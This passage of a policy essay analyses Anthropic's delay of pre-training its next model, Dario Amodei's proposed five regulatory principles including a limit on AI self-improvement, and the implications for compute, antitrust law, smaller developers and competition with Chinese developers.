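Anthropic's smaller research projects continued while it delayed pre-training its next model. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the staff who moved to safety and other work came mainly from the reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference teams. Their move may slow capabilities research more than a brief change in chip use would.

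The delay might have freed chip time worth roughly $130 million to $310 million, based on Anthropic's spending in the first half of 2026. In that period it spent $5.93 billion on compute for research, training and internal use, or about $1.4 billion every six weeks. The range is based on final training runs alone, because the rest of Anthropic's R&D could continue during the delay. It holds if those runs take a similar share of R&D compute spending at Anthropic as at the three companies whose accounts Denain and Wu studied, where the share was between about 10 and 23 percent.

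A developer may also recover some of the lost time. If its training compute grows fivefold a year, it grows by about 20 percent in six weeks. A run that starts in January could be 20 percent larger than the one planned for November, and better algorithms could add to that gain. The next model would still be late, but the one after it might be delayed by less than six weeks.

The effect of the 14-day wait depends on how much a new model speeds up research. Suppose researchers work f times as fast with the new model as with the old one. If they have to keep using the old one for w days, they lose

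w × (1 − 1/f) days

of progress. If f is 1.5, a 14-day wait costs them about five days. It costs nothing if the new model is no better at research than the old one, so the rule applies most strongly when AI is improving AI fastest. UA.News reports that Amodei compares it to the control rods that slow a nuclear reactor.

### Whether Amodei's proposed law would limit compute

Amodei wants Congress to turn measures like these into law for all frontier developers. His five principles are risk assessments, testing and auditing by the government or licensed outsiders, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI systems can improve themselves, and pacing of the frontier.

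Under the speed limit, a developer could not use a much more capable model to improve its next ones for an initial period of 60 to 90 days, with narrow exceptions for safety work. A government agency could extend the period. If f is 1.5, each wait would delay progress by 20 to 30 days. Developers would still decide how much compute to buy and how much of it to run.

The pacing principle comes closer to a limit on compute. According to UA.News, Amodei thinks a law based on it could either limit the compute that companies devote to making AI more capable or forbid them to train or deploy models above certain capability levels unless their safeguards were good enough. He prefers the capability thresholds and would let an expert agency set them, but he suggests no figures.

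The law he wants could therefore stop a particular training run without capping compute. A developer whose run was blocked could use the same chips to serve customers, do safety research or test better algorithms. Like a perplexity limit, the thresholds would apply no matter how little compute a developer needed to reach them. But a regulator may not know how capable a model will be until the developer has trained most of it.

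The AI Futures Project suggests starting with the simplest option, a temporary mandatory pause on making frontier models more capable, and moving to more complicated rules later. If developers had to spend all their compute on serving customers during the pause, their chips would stay in use, but almost no compute would go toward improving capabilities. Neither of Anthropic's delays has this effect.

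### Antitrust law

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree on how much they will produce or when they will release it. A pact to postpone better AI models could look very much like such an agreement. A good motive is not a sufficient defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work, but the Supreme Court rejected the argument.

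Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. Infobae reports that he wants the US government to grant an antitrust exemption so that competitors can talk. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that companies "can and should voluntarily work together to set standards" without waiting for legislation.

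The antitrust risk is greatest when competing developers agree on release dates or on how fast each may expand. Courts are more tolerant of technical safety standards, which can help competition by giving buyers confidence in a product. A company that delays its own model without consulting anyone has made no agreement, so Anthropic's six-week delay should be safe. Companies are also allowed to lobby together for a law that would slow them all down.

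Public conditional promises can carry antitrust risk. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission acted against Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts, after its executives used a call with investors to signal its terms for ending a price war. The commission could object without any rival accepting the offer. An AI developer whose chief executive publicly promises to delay its next model by three months if competitors do the same might face a similar complaint, even though this kind of promise works best in an assurance game.

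Consumers brought an antitrust lawsuit in September 2026, the same month Amodei published his first essay. Whether or not the claim has merit, the suit shows a weakness in relying on officials for an exemption. The Justice Department can send companies a letter saying it does not intend to challenge a plan, but customers can still sue and, if they win, recover three times their losses. An act of Congress that authorised the agreement or imposed the delay itself would protect companies better.

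Antitrust law probably rules out the simplest agreement, a private deal to delay, but leaves room for common tests and incident reports. These can still help in an assurance game, where developers mainly need to know what the others are doing. Lawyers are already advising developers on how to limit the legal risks of safety agreements, as in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, November 2026).

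### Smaller developers

Critics suspect that the leading companies want rules because rules would protect them. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that only rich, established companies could afford to comply, and that open models may be the main long-term threat to Anthropic's business. It also questions the evaluators' independence, reporting that METR gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. The article notes that METR says it takes no money from AI companies. It also reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years for evaluation.

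The cost argument has some merit. Accenture's fee is $200 million a year, about 0.3 percent of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. The same fee would be 40 percent of revenue for a developer with annual revenue of $500 million. A smaller company might not need such an expensive evaluation, but part of the cost of any audit doesn't depend on the developer's size.

Amodei responds that the law should apply only to companies at or near the frontier. That would exempt most start-ups until they came close to the leaders, which is also when they might begin to take the leaders' customers.

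Whether a delay helps the leaders depends a good deal on the type of rule. Suppose the leader is four months ahead of its nearest rival, and a regulator blocks all models above the leader's present level for six months. The rival reaches that level after four months and waits for the remaining two, so the lead is gone when the block ends. If every developer instead has to pause for six months at its current level, the leader stays four months ahead. A ban on buying more chips would favour the leaders most, because they already have so many. Amodei's preference for capability thresholds is therefore hard to explain as a plan to hold back rivals. However, a leader would keep selling its existing models during the block, and a newcomer might need a better model than those to win any customers.

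The economist Alex Tabarrok, whom UA.News cites, doubts the charge for another reason. He says companies usually capture regulators slowly and out of public view, whereas the public is watching this debate closely and is wary of the industry. His argument applies less to the later stage, when an agency sets the exact thresholds and fewer people are paying attention.

### Chinese developers

A delay that covers only American companies may give Chinese ones time to catch up. By ChinaTalk's estimate, Chinese developers trail by six to seven months. At their present pace, they would close about a fifth of that gap during Anthropic's six-week delay, but only if the other leading American companies waited too.

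The estimate of the present gap is close to Epoch AI's average of about seven months, which is based on public release dates. That average may understate the American lead by around two months, according to ChinaTalk, because American companies often use their best models internally before releasing them.

ChinaTalk's other estimate, that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind with no American models to follow, starts from compute. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, finds that the leading US laboratories have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones and that this should produce a lead of about 13 months. The delay formula gives the same result if compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve 2.5-fold:

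ln(16) / (ln(5) + ln(2.5)) = 1.1 years

The think tank estimates that Chinese developers make up about 6.5 months by distilling American models. ChinaTalk estimates a slightly larger total benefit from being a follower, partly because followers can also buy training data more cheaply a few months later.

How much of their lead American developers would lose by slowing down depends on how much followers could still gain by copying them. The 15 percent cap on capabilities compute would delay American developers by about seven months if algorithms kept improving at the usual rate. Without any copying, their lead would fall from 13 months to six. If copying still let followers close half of that remaining lead, three months would be left. If it still let them recover 6.5 months, the lead would disappear. ChinaTalk's more optimistic conclusion depends on followers having less to copy when the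 leaders slow down, which is plausible but hard to test before a slowdown happens.

Delaying the release of models is less risky than delaying their training. ChinaTalk argues that if American companies withheld each new model for another six months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the relative positions might hardly change. But delaying a release doesn't slow the growth of capabilities inside the company, so it would do little about the danger that worries Amodei most, AI systems that speed up the development of their successors.

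American companies are also trying to make their models harder to copy. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that hiding its models' full reasoning, along with other measures, has cut the data that distillers harvest by 90 to 99 percent. It expects attackers to find ways around these measures. Coding ability is especially hard to protect, because customers have to see the code and many of the steps a model takes on their computers. ChinaTalk reports that the Chinese technology company Alibaba ran a campaign of 151 million exchanges with Claude that targeted software engineering and long tasks.

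An agreement with China would avoid the need to rely on a shrinking lead, but neither government seemed eager for one when Amodei first proposed it. President Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development. Someone who believes the winner takes everything assigns a very high value to g, and is therefore likely to face a prisoner's dilemma even if the danger is great.

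Amodei's plan asks China to cooperate while the United States tightens its controls on chips, which makes an agreement harder to reach. He argues that the controls would let democracies slow down without losing their lead. They may, but they could also convince Chinese leaders that the offer is a trick and make them less likely to cooperate. The New Indian Express argues that sharing evidence about dangerous incidents would do more to persuade China to hold back. In September, the White House took a first step by moving to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

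For the longer term, Amodei has suggested an international speed limit on self-improving AI, modelled on the SALT agreements of the 1970s, which capped American and Soviet nuclear missiles. The New Indian Express objects that satellites could count missile launchers but can't show whether the AI in a data centre is training its successor or answering users' questions. It prefers the example of the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them, but still allowed underground tests. An agreement with China that followed this example would begin with what inspectors can already check, such as the number of chips at declared sites.
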